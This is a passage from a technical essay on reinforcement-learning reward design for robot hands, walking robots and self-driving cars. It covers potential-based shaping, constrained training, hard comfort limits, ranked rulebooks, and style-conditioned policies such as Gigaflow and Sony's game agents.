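Potential-based hints are a poor fix for a hand that avoids contact. They add the same constant to the return of every policy, so a beginner that touches the block clumsily still scores below one that keeps still, and keeping still remains a local optimum. The hints can still affect which actions an imperfect learner tries first, and they give it earlier feedback about progress. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that learning speed depends on the designer's choice of potential.

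Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested such hints on a simulated humanoid learning to run. Three hints favored an upright body, a set height and well-aligned legs. The researchers gave them either as ordinary rewards at every step or as potential differences, with ten training runs for each version. The potential version learned only marginally faster, but its results varied less between runs and depended much less on the exact weights, which could save a designer a good deal of tuning.

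Robots trained without the hints tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both versions corrected this. A true potential would not have made the better gait score any higher relative to the others, though it could have helped training find it. But Jeon and colleagues had left γ out of the hint, because training was unstable with it. The hint they used was therefore

Φ(next state) − Φ(state) = [γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next state)

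The last part doesn't cancel. With the discount rate of 0.99 used in training, it adds a small reward for good posture at each step, equal to 1% of the potential. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that dropping γ gives up the guarantee. Some of the improvement in gait may come from this added posture reward.

Designers can also let the potential change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this, using a model that interprets images and text to keep improving the potential. Bahrpeyma warns that when training reuses stored experience, the terms no longer cancel if the software updates the potential of the next state but keeps the old value for the state before it.

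### Starting from a competent policy

The robot can avoid the beginner's problem if it has some skill before reinforcement learning begins. Someone can steer the hand by remote control, record some careful presses and train the policy to imitate them.

The imitation doesn't have to be very good. Suppose the hand learns a quarter-second press that incurs a penalty of 0.6 whether or not it succeeds. If 70% of its presses succeed, a press returns 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average, and training tends to make the hand press more often. At 50%, a press returns −0.1 on average, and the hand may drift back to idling. The designer can measure the average return before training starts by running the imitated policy a few dozen times and scoring it under the full reward.

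Skill at the task may not be enough. Under the full penalty, a policy that always succeeds by slamming gets a return of 1 − 4.99 = −3.99, which is worse than a clumsy touch that usually fails. Such a policy needs the penalties introduced gradually, just like a policy from the first stage of a curriculum. Demonstrations have an advantage here because they can be gentle from the start.

Recorded experience may help even without a trained policy. On two tasks, with two seeds each, Freitag and colleagues erased the trained networks when they introduced the penalties but kept the stored experience. Training was briefly unstable, then reached a similar final performance. A designer could also store demonstrations and score them under any reward weights, if the recordings include the forces.

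A robot's controls can also give it some competence before training. Hwangbo and colleagues' network outputs target positions for the joints, so an untrained ANYmal starts out standing. If the network produced torques directly, the robot would fall in many early attempts.

Designers can also use potentials to pass on what an earlier policy learned. Bahrpeyma notes that, for simple learners that keep a table of expected returns, adding a potential-based hint has the same effect on learning as starting the table at the values of Φ. The designer can therefore use an old policy's expected returns as the potential. If those returns are wrong, learning may be slow, but the best policy stays the same.

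Engineers can also make a physical robot's early attempts easier. In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2018) used "training wheels", or temporary hardware changes, to teach a robot leg to hop. For the hand, padding on the block might soften the first clumsy touches without changing the penalty formula. The hand would then have to practise on the bare block before anyone trusted it with one.

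### Which method fits which failure

Training once without the penalties and scoring one good attempt under the full reward is usually enough to choose a method.

| What the designer finds | What to try |
|---|---|
| The robot learns the task without penalties but idles with them, and a good attempt outscores idling | Teach the task first and then raise the penalties, or start from gentle demonstrations. Curiosity about the penalty is an alternative for contact tasks. |
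| The robot fails even without penalties | Use potential-based hints or demonstrations. Delaying the penalties won't help. |
| The robot learns the task and loses it as the penalties rise | Score the earlier policy and a gentler attempt under the final reward. If either beats the new policy, raise the weight more slowly. If neither does, the final weight is too high. |
| The robot ends attempts early to escape penalties | Check what an early ending earns compared with carrying on, and correct the reward for endings. |
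| A good attempt scores below idling | Change the reward. No schedule or starting policy will make the task worth doing. |
| Early mistakes would damage the robot | Begin in simulation, with demonstrations or with temporary protection. A penalty only discourages damage, so a hard limit may be necessary as well. |

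## Hard limits as an alternative to penalties

A penalty only subtracts from the reward, so the best policy still misbehaves whenever that gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Rowe and colleagues' penalty is 0.05 for each tenth of a second, so half a second of harsh braking that breaks one comfort limit subtracts 0.25. A crash at 10 m/s subtracts 4 and, if it ends the drive, also forfeits the 1 point for arriving. Harsh braking therefore raises the return if it cuts the risk of such a crash by more than five percentage points, which few passengers would object to. But it also raises the return if it improves the chance of arriving in time by more than 25 percentage points, even when nobody is in danger.

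Instead of a penalty, designers can set a hard limit, either by capping how much unwanted behavior the policy is allowed during training or by removing the unwanted actions from the robot's controls.

### A budget in place of a weight

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps the quantity to maximise apart from the quantity to bound:

maximise expected task return, subject to expected cost ≤ budget

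The cost might be the number of harsh steps in a drive. Many training methods turn this back into a single formula, called the Lagrangian:

task return − λ × (cost − budget)

The number λ, which is never negative, is called a multiplier. If λ is fixed, the part λ × budget is a constant that no policy can change. What remains is the task return minus λ times the cost, which is an ordinary penalty with weight λ. As Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a designer who fixes the weights of a reward has in effect chosen the multipliers in advance. Constrained training adjusts them instead:

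next λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − budget))

Suppose the budget is 2 harsh steps per drive, λ is 0.05 and the step size is 0.01. If the cars average 6 harsh steps, λ rises to 0.09, and it keeps rising as long as the average stays above 2. If they average 1, λ falls. If it reaches zero, driving more smoothly no longer increases the reward. The designer chooses how much harsh braking to tolerate, and training adjusts λ to try to meet that limit.

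Sometimes no fixed reward weights produce the required behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a robot that moves between a central region and two outer ones. From the centre it can go to either outer region, where it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Suppose each step in the centre earns 1 and each step in an outer region earns λ. If λ is below 1, the best policy returns to the centre every other step, which leaves half the robot's time for the two outer regions together instead of the required two thirds. If λ is above 1, the robot stays away from the centre. At exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward does not favour the right one. Giving the outer regions different weights makes the robot neglect one of them.

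Their solution is to give the policy the current multipliers as input and keep updating them while the robot runs. The reward for visiting a neglected region grows until the robot goes there. They prove that if some policy can meet all the requirements with some margin, the robot meets them in the long run and comes close to the best possible score.

### Limits for walking robots

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. They used only three reward terms, for following commands, keeping torque low and keeping actions smooth. They expressed the other requirements as ten kinds of constraint, including ones on joint angles, body contact, foot slip and gait rhythm.

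The limits have physical units, so an engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet 10 centimetres can specify that directly. The robot's description file often supplies its joint limits. When the team moved to a new robot, they had to retune only the torque weight, starting from a value scaled by the robot's mass. In contrast, the walking reward of Bohlinger and Peters has 23 terms, and few of their weights mean anything to someone who hasn't watched the robot walk.

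An untrained robot breaks many of its limits, so Kim and colleagues loosen each one temporarily:

current limit = max(final limit, current cost + α × final limit)

If the feet slip at 0.8 m/s on average, the final limit is 0.1 m/s and α is 0.5, the current limit is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85 m/s. This limit tightens as the robot improves. A logarithmic term in the objective drops steeply as the average slip speed nears the current limit. The effect resembles introducing penalties in stages, except that each limit tightens separately, according to the robot's progress.

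*CaT* (2024) enforces limits by ending training attempts with a probability that depends on the violation. The paper applies this method to both safety and style on a small four-legged robot. *SoloParkour* (2024) expresses the same idea as a formula in which a violation of strength δ multiplies all reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ. With δ at 0.2, a robot that would have earned 50 more points loses 10, and one that would have earned 5 more loses 1. The loss from a given violation therefore depends on how much reward the robot has left to earn.

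This works only if future rewards are positive, so *SoloParkour* adds 0.5 for every step survived and, like Bohlinger and Peters, sets negative totals to zero. From the start of training, the strongest violations of its hard constraints can cancel all future reward. For softer constraints, *SoloParkour* raises the maximum δ gradually so that the robot can discover agile movements first.

### What an average lets through

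A limit on average cost does not protect every drive. If a car may brake harshly for one time step per drive on average, it can complete 99 drives smoothly and then brake harshly for 100 steps, or ten seconds, on the next without exceeding the limit.

Kim and colleagues limit the average only for quantities where the average matters, such as foot slip, which a robot cannot wholly avoid on ice. For events that should almost never happen, such as the trunk hitting the ground, they limit the share of time steps in which the event occurs. They would like to set this limit to zero, but a policy that explores by acting partly at random can hardly meet it, so they use a small value.

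A designer can also limit the chance that an attempt includes any breach. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to do so with an ordinary budget on the expected number of unsafe steps. Ignoring discounting, if that number is at most 0.01 per attempt, then at most one attempt in a hundred can include an unsafe step. The budget is stricter than necessary, because it also excludes some robots that meet the one-in-a-hundred limit. For example, a robot that takes 50 unsafe steps in one of every hundred attempts averages 0.5 unsafe steps per attempt, which exceeds the budget even though 99% of its attempts are safe.

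*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a form in which the total cost of an attempt must stay within its budget with probability 1. If the budget is above zero, this form still allows some unsafe steps, but it doesn't let 99 good drives make up for one that exceeds the budget.

### Comfort limits in the controls

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prevent the policy from driving harshly. Each of their comfort profiles limits forward acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, forward jerk and sideways jerk. Their experiments use the "aggressive" profile, whose limits are at the extremes of human driving, and the stricter "normal" profile.

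Every tenth of a second, the policy chooses one of 91 actions, arranged in a grid of 7 accelerations and 13 steering rates. Before each choice, the simulator works out what the car may do next:

1. The jerk limits and the last acceleration fix how far the acceleration can change. A car that is braking at 1 m/s² with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, for example, can brake at between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s² in the next step. The limits on acceleration itself may narrow this range further.
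2. Sideways acceleration depends on both speed and steering. The simulator tries 17 steering rates and calculates which forward accelerations would keep each one within the limits.
3. It finds a large rectangle of permitted combinations, which includes the last steering rate if possible.
4. It spreads the 91 actions across that rectangle. The middle action repeats the previous command whenever the limits allow it.

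The policy also receives the edges of the rectangle and the previous command, because the same action now means different things in different situations.

A simpler method keeps the original grid and clips any excessive command to the nearest permitted value. This loses fine control at speed, because sideways acceleration at a given steering angle grows with the square of the speed. For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles and a sideways limit of 3 m/s², the largest permitted steering angle is about 19 degrees at 5 m/s, 5 degrees at 10 m/s and half a degree at 30 m/s. On a motorway, nearly all the steering commands in a grid suited to parking would exceed the limit, and clipping would reduce them to two commands, the hardest permitted left and right.

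Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained each version with three seeds on 80,000 traffic scenes and tested it on 10,000 others. The policy drove every car in a scene for up to 9.1 seconds.

| Limits | How the software applies them | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive profile | Clipping | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive profile | Adaptive grid | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
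| Normal profile | Clipping | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal profile | Adaptive grid | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Without the limits, cars exceeded the aggressive profile on well over a quarter of their steps, and the worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. The limits reduced the worst overshoot to 0.26%, which occurred when the steering could not physically turn any further. The adaptive grid helped less than one would expect from the argument about lost control. It improved goal completion by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and under the normal profile it led to more collisions than clipping did.

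The cars also drove close to the limits. With the adaptive grid and the aggressive profile, they accelerated or braked harder than the normal profile allows on about 74% of steps. Limits don't rank the actions they permit, and the training reward contained only simple terms, such as those for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore regard limits and rewards as complementary, with the reward setting the style within the limits.

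### Whether comfort is a safe default

The share of cars that collided was more than three times as high with the aggressive profile as without limits, and almost five times as high with the normal one. Part of the first increase arises only because the cars without limits avoided some collisions by moving in ways that no real car could. But the aggressive profile is much stricter than a real car's physical limits, so it probably also prevents some useful emergency manoeuvres. The second increase, from 1.65% with the aggressive profile to 2.27% with the normal one, is harder to dismiss because human drivers do make the movements that the normal profile forbids.

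A car limited to gentle braking can still be safe if it leaves more room. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) limits a car's actions so that it can always stop behind the car ahead. It calculates the distance needed to stop from speed v at a deceleration of b as v²/2b. Suppose the follower drives at 25 m/s, the leader drives at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². They need 39 and 25 metres to stop, so the follower needs a gap of 14 metres plus a safety margin. If a comfort limit holds the follower to 2 m/s² while the leader can still brake at 8 m/s², the follower needs 156 metres to stop and a gap of 131 metres plus the margin. Few cars leave that much room in traffic. In Rothenhäusler and colleagues' experiment, training with tighter limits evidently did not make the car cautious enough to make up for its weaker braking.

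A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved hard limits on braking. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software of an Uber test car limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the software alerted the operator and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake at full force, even to make an unavoidable crash less severe. It also delayed braking for a second after detecting an emergency, because Uber's engineers worried about false alarms.

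The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². Even if it had started braking at once, it would have slowed by only about 3.6 m/s in those 1.2 seconds. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With the same maximum braking, the car would then have slowed by about 7.2 m/s in the same time. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

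The software had repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian and the operator was looking away from the road, so the jerk limit was not the main cause. But the case shows why one comfort limit should not apply to every situation. A car could switch to looser limits in an emergency if it recognises the emergency early enough.

### Forces that a limit handles badly

Huang and colleagues considered hard limits for their robot hand but rejected them. Hammering a nail or turning a stiff lever takes a brief burst of force, and a torque limit high enough to allow that burst also allows the same force during the rest of the movement, when it isn't needed. A limit that changes with the situation would help, but someone would have to specify when the hand may use more force.

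They also considered a budget for total impact, but setting one requires knowing the smallest impact the task needs. Under their formula, even a five-second press has a total impact of about 0.10. If the budget were an average of 0.05 per attempt, the hand could meet it by pressing slowly on half its attempts and doing nothing on the others. If the same limit applied to every attempt, the hand could never press.

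Hard limits suit smoothness poorly for a different reason. A joint has a maximum angle, but no particular amount of jerk separates smooth motion from rough, and the comfort studies disagree about the threshold. Kim and colleagues turned most of their preferences into constraints but kept torque and smoothness as reward terms. This division makes sense if less torque is always better and any amount is allowed up to the motor's maximum.

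Early in training, a limit in the controls that keeps the hand from moving fast enough to hit the block hard also makes the policy less likely to learn to avoid contact. A budget does not offer the same protection, because a rising multiplier can discourage exploration just as a penalty does.

### Ranking the objectives

Limits can also conflict. A car may have to cross a double line to avoid an obstacle, and a program that treats both rules as absolute then has no permitted action. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) ranks the rules instead. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. For speeding, this might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed, and for a collision, the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No outcome is ruled out, so even if a collision is unavoidable,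 the program can still favor braking because it makes the violation less severe.

One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. Since avoiding collisions ranks above obeying road markings, a car with an obstacle in its lane crosses the double line. If an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane, a further rule can give priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

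Rankings can express style too. Suppose a car can either squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or leave the lane to give it more room. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks above clearance and moves over if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues also allow the two rules to be unranked, which leaves the choice to the planner's developers.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) allows rules for comfort and user preference. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats a weighted sum as the special case in which all rules have equal rank. A designer can therefore rank the rule against collisions highest and use weights to trade comfort against progress at a lower rank, so that no gain in comfort can outweigh a collision.

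Strict ranking is awkward when the higher rule measures a risk that is never quite zero. If collision risk ranks above comfort, the smallest reduction in risk justifies any amount of harsh braking, and comfort matters only when two options carry exactly the same risk. A threshold avoids this problem because options that meet it tie on the higher rule, which lets the lower rules decide. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with ranked rules, includes rules that require the time to collision and the distance to other cars to stay above set values.

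Censi and colleagues use rulebooks in a planner that compares possible routes and movements before the car makes them. Reinforcement learning needs a number at each step. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, build a ranking into those numbers by sorting states into tiers. With three tiers, and attempts that end at an obstacle or the goal, the rule is:

obstacle reward < background reward / (1 − γ) < goal reward

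The middle quantity is the return from staying in background states forever. Reaching the goal must be better than that, and hitting an obstacle must be worse.

In a small grid world with γ = 0.9, Zhou and colleagues tried a reward of −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary squares and 0 for the goal. The order looks right, but wandering forever returns −9, so stepping into the lava, which ends the attempt, can score better than continuing. They then sampled 1,000 rewards with the same order. In 90.5% of cases, the resulting policy was worse than another available one, meaning that the other was at least as likely to have reached the goal, and no more likely to have hit lava, after any number of steps. Rewards that satisfy their inequality cannot produce such a policy.

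Adding more tiers requires very large differences in reward. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for each tier must be more than 100 times the penalty for the tier above it. If smooth driving has a penalty of 1 per step and arrival has none, the penalty must exceed 100 per step for harsh driving and 10,000 for a collision. Taking a single harsh step immediately then incurs a larger penalty than driving smoothly for ever without arriving. That ordering suits a robot carrying nitroglycerine, but most passengers would accept braking hard once to get home.

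### Style first, with a minimum for the task

Wen and colleagues put the limit on the task and maximise style:

maximise style return, subject to task return ≥ α × best known task return

With α at 0.9, the robot can give up to a tenth of its task return to move in the preferred way. The designer chooses how much performance to trade for style and doesn't have to specify how smooth the motion must be.

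Training begins with the task alone, which gives the first estimate of the best task return. It then adds style, which Wen and colleagues measure by similarity to recorded movements. A multiplier shifts the emphasis towards the task when task performance is below the minimum and towards style when it is above. The minimum rises whenever the robot beats its previous best.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to reach a target and was given demonstrations that followed a wavy path. With α at 1.0 the arm ignored the demonstrations, at 0.9 it adopted some of their shape, and at 0.8 it followed them fully while still meeting the task requirement. In another simulation, a humanoid was given demonstrations from flat ground. Fixed weights that gave style half the total produced close imitation, but the humanoid failed on stairs and stepping stones. Adjustable weights maintained task performance and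 produced closer imitation than the other policies that could do the task.

On a real four-legged ANYmal robot walking at 2 m/s, mechanical work fell 14.5% compared with training on the task alone, from 1,337 to 1,143 joules per run. The reported spread was about 450 to 515 joules, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The feet also stayed in the air longer, for 0.37 seconds per step instead of 0.28, and Wen and colleagues describe the trot as more natural and agile.

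The meaning of α depends on what counts as the task. Wen and colleagues' task reward for this robot already includes penalties on torque, joint acceleration and unwanted contact, so the permitted 10% loss can come from any of these as well as from following commands less accurately. The fraction also doesn't work if the best return is negative. Pathare and colleagues' truck lost about €9 a trip at best, so requiring 90% of that return would mean losing no more than €8.10, which is better than the best policy achieved. Because the requirement applies to an average, a car could meet it by driving well on nine trips and failing to arrive on the tenth. If that failure might be a crash, safety needs a separate limit.

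## Training one policy whose style can be set afterwards

With a weight, a budget or a ranking, the designer settles the balance between task and style before training. An owner who later wants a gentler hand or a brisker car then needs a new policy. *Reward conditioning* avoids the retraining by training one policy under many weight settings and giving it the current ones as input:

1. At the start of each attempt, draw the weights at random from ranges that the designer has chosen.
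2. Use those weights to calculate the reward throughout the attempt.
3. Feed the weights to the policy as extra inputs, next to the sensor readings.
4. After training, stop drawing and let a person or another program choose the inputs.

Without the third step, training with randomly drawn weights would produce the same policy as training with a fixed weight of 1. The return is a weighted sum, so its average over weights drawn evenly between 0 and 2 equals the return at a weight of 1.

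Distelzweig and colleagues give their simulated cars ten such inputs. The table shows six of them, with the values that define three ready-made drivers.

| Input | Range in training | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (m/s) | 5 to 50 | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Shortest time to collision without a penalty (s) | 0 to 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Collision penalty, before the part for speed | 0 to 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
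| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort penalty | 0 to 0.033 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Lane centring | 0 to 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The first two inputs are thresholds, and crossing either one subtracts 0.1 from the reward per time step. The policy with adjustable style has 637,000 trainable parameters, slightly more than the 614,000 in a policy with a fixed reward.

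Someone still has to choose the weights, first as ranges and later as a setting. Distelzweig and colleagues acknowledge that the design effort shifts to finding a good distribution of weights. The ranges also limit what a user can ask for. The collision penalty has a maximum of 3, which the cautious driver already uses, so a user cannot ask for more than the 4.5 successful trips per crash calculated earlier. And because the reward is a weighted sum, a user cannot select a moderate policy that scores best under no set of weights.

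### Traffic made of many kinds of driver

Random weights also solve a problem in self-play driving. If every simulated car runs the same policy with the same preferences, the policy learns to deal only with drivers like itself.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that puts up to 150 road users on one map. Each gets its own random reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. The policy takes these weights as input, along with whether it is controlling a car, a truck, a bicycle or a pedestrian. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. No car receives another car's weights, so each has to drive among neighbours whose intentions are hidden from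 it.

One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and blamed none on the policy. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other drivers who ran a light. On another benchmark, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

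They also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. That figure comes from self-play, where the other road users run the same policy, so it doesn't show how the car would perform among road users that run a different one. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a policy trained without conditioning in different kinds of traffic. In difficult scenes, it caused a collision in 0.5% of drives among copies of itself, 4% among simple rule-based cars, and 21% among cars that replayed recorded human driving and could not react to it.

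Conditioning probably narrows this gap, but the evidence is indirect. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a conditioned policy by the same recipe and scored it on the same benchmark. It scored 56 out of 100 among replayed cars and 49 among rule-based cars, compared with 37 and 45 for the policy without conditioning. The conditioned policy also had a richer reward and different controls, and either could account for part of the gain.

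Other work from 2026 has extended Gigaflow or tried to repair it. Rowe and colleagues used randomised weights to train a teacher that receives exact positions, then trained a camera-based policy to imitate it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a partial replication in Tartu, confirmed that the weights produced the intended variety of driving. *SHRED* gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and physics, because in Gigaflow they all follow the same equations of motion and differ mainly in their inputs.

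Randomising preferences may still leave out the conventions that human drivers share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can settle on effective conventions that are incompatible with people. If so, the cautious and the aggressive driver may be equally hard for a human to interpret. They address this with a small amount of human driving data. When Wei and colleagues adapted this approach to their conditioned policy, the average score on randomly chosen scenes was 69.9, compared with 68.2 after the same amount of ordinary extra training, and there was no difference on the most interactive scenes.

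### Cautious, normal and aggressive, as measured

Distelzweig and colleagues tested each of their three profiles on one car in rule-based traffic. The aggressive car collided most often, as intended, and the other two collided equally rarely. The cautious car was much less comfortable than the normal one, even though its comfort penalty was more than twice as high. It kept braking to stay under its low speed limit and adjusting its speed to hold a large gap to the car ahead.

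Changing one input at a time confirms part of this explanation. Lowering the normal driver's speed limit from 20 to 10 m/s reduced its average speed by 2.2 m/s and raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 4.83 per drive. Setting the time-to-collision threshold to zero raised at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.8% of drives and made the car 0.74 m/s faster. The "cautious" style does not give passengers a smooth ride. Its name is also relative. Of the three drivers, the aggressive one stayed closest to the paths of the recorded human drivers, partly because its speed was nearest to theirs. One cautious car waited at the entrance to an intersection for the whole scene.

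Wei and colleagues tested their policy at the normal setting, at the aggressive setting and halfway between. They then trained it further to correct its failures. Their program takes a failed drive, returns to an earlier moment and retries in five styles. A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident as a result. If the retry succeeds again with fresh random draws, they train the policy to drive that way with its inputs set to normal.

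| Setting | Score before | At-fault collisions before | Score after | At-fault collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.53 | 3.75% | 66.61 | 2.57% |
| Halfway | 64.21 | 4.03% | 73.55 | 1.79% |
| Aggressive | 69.85 | 4.38% | 73.60 | 1.92% |

Before the extra training, more aggressive driving led to higher scores and more collisions, and the halfway setting fell between the two extremes on both measures. Aggression raises the score because a drive that misses its goal scores zero. At the normal setting, 23% of drives in difficult scenes ran out of time, though each drive lasted only about nine seconds.

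After the extra training, the normal setting had the most at-fault collisions of the three. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the order may change if the training is repeated. Still, there is reason to expect the labels to drift, because the method teaches the policy to respond to the normal weights with driving it had produced under other weights. Those inputs then no longer represent the reward they originally described. Anyone who retrains a conditioned policy needs to measure all its settings again, including those the retraining did not target.

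### Eighteen ways to fight a machine

Capobianco and colleagues at Sony built what they call coachable agents for two commercial video games and a simulated walking humanoid. Their reward is the usual weighted sum, task reward + Σ θᵢ × styleᵢ, and the policy takes the weights as input. A positive weight encourages a style, a negative one discourages it, and zero means no preference.

In *Horizon Forbidden West*, a player fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six other weapons. The 18 styles reward damage done with one weapon, damage of one kind such as fire or frost, or the removal of certain parts from the machine. Learning each style separately would take a lot of play, so the training program reuses each recorded moment. For example, if the agent hits a machine with a frost arrow while its weights reward spear damage, the hit earns no style reward. But the weights don't affect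 what the arrow does once it is fired, so the program can replace them with weights that reward frost damage and recalculate the reward. Each time the program retrieves a stored moment, it calculates the reward under the original weights and four newly sampled sets. Without this rescoring, the agents won less often and followed the requested style less closely.

Drawing all 18 weights independently, as Gigaflow does with its driving weights, worked badly. Nearly every fight would contain many conflicting requests, such as doing most of the damage with the spear and also most of it with traps. Almost none would ask for a single style, as players do. Capobianco and colleagues instead activated one style, with a random weight, in 87% of fights and no style in 3%. They kept independent draws for the remaining 10%. Always giving the active style the exact weight used later in testing also did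 worse than varying it.

In 57,000 test fights across five trained policies, the requested weapon or kind of damage generally dominated. Capobianco and colleagues also trained specialists on a single style each, and these were not always better than the coachable agent. Asked for electric-shock damage, the coachable agent won 99% of its fights and the specialist 71%, although the specialist did more of its damage in the requested way (56% against 41%). For removing canisters, the coachable agent won 96% and the specialist 65%, and the two followed the style about equally well. The researchers suggest that practising other styles improves exploration and gives the network more useful internal features. If that explanation is right, conditioning may also help a robot hand that gets stuck avoiding contact, because attempts with a low penalty weight would teach the same network how to press,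 but these experiments did not test that.

### Pace, tyres and drifting

The trade-off between styles is clearer in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, where the weights penalise tyre wear and fuel use. The researchers started training attempts with tyres up to about three quarters worn and with varied amounts of fuel, so that the policy would experience situations where saving matters. At the strongest settings, the car could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but was 2 to 3 seconds slower per lap.

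Whether longer tyre life is worth the slower laps depends on the race. Suppose a race has 48 laps, and tyres last 10 laps at full pace and 16 with maximum care. The fast car needs four stops and the careful one two. If the careful car is 2.5 seconds a lap slower, it loses 120 seconds over the race, so it finishes ahead only if each stop adds more than a minute. A team with quicker stops would want an intermediate setting, or would raise the weight only when a few extra laps save a stop. With a fixed weight, each of these strategies would need its own training run.

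Capobianco and colleagues also trained with negative weights on the tyre-saving term, which turn the penalty for wear into a reward. According to the main text of their paper, the car then learned to drift, sliding through corners with its rear wheels spinning. The appendix instead describes the drifting policy as using four weights on how far the tyres slip. By either account, a user who set such a weight below zero would get a different driving technique, not just less concern for the tyres.

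The aggressiveness control in the same game uses distances in metres, which are easier to interpret than weights. A user sets a margin of up to 2 metres in front and behind and up to 1 metre at the sides, and the reward subtracts the amount by which the car intrudes on it. With smaller side margins, cars won more races and had more collisions, whether they started at the front or the back. A user can also set the humanoid's step length in metres, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.65, and combine it with one of three arm poses. In tests at a short and a long step, the humanoid met the request about 95% of the time.

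### Separate dials for a passenger

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, designed their controls for the person in the car. Their policy drives in the simulator CARLA using camera images in which each pixel carries a label such as "road" or "vehicle". A fixed core reward covers progress, collisions, lane keeping and the speed limit. Four further rewards have adjustable weights:

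| Dial | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | Strong acceleration and fast turning, without rapid switching between throttle and brake |
| Comfort | Small changes in steering, throttle, speed and acceleration, and low jerk |
| Speed | Staying close to a target speed based on the limit |
| Efficiency | Little throttle and little acceleration at a good speed |

The efficiency reward multiplies its parts, so a stationary car earns nothing for saving fuel. The method is multi-objective because, during training, the software estimates the future reward for each objective separately and applies the weights to those estimates. The software also reuses stored experience under other weights, much as Sony's agents do.

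The comfort setting is gentler than the alternatives but not clearly comfortable. At a right turn, the car set entirely to comfort averaged about 2 m/s and reached a sideways acceleration of 0.9 m/s². Set entirely to aggressiveness, it reached a sideways acceleration of 4.2 m/s². By the limits that de Winkel and colleagues measured for sideways pushes, the first acceleration is "so-so" and the second is more than twice the level that the typical participant called terrible.

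Surmann and colleagues then raised each weight from 0 to 1 in six steps, with 20 drives per step. More weight on speed gave faster driving, more on comfort gave slower driving with less jerk, and more on aggressiveness gave stronger acceleration and more jerk. More weight on efficiency reduced acceleration without changing the average speed. All the changes were statistically significant. But the four weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. A car with full weight on comfort has no weight on speed, so its slower driving may come from the added weight on comfort or the lost weight on speed.

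The policy also drove poorly overall. It completed 57% of its routes on average, and the researchers left traffic lights out of the task. They report collision rates averaged over 540 combinations of weights, so a passenger can't tell how often the policy crashes at a given setting, or whether aggressive settings lead to more crashes than comfortable ones.

### How to check a dial

One check follows from the mathematics of weighted sums. Let policy A be the best one when a style term has weight θ, and policy B the best when the weight is a larger number θ′. Write S for the total of the style term over an attempt and T for the rest of the return. Because each policy is best at its own weight,

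T_A + θ × S_A ≥ T_B + θ × S_B

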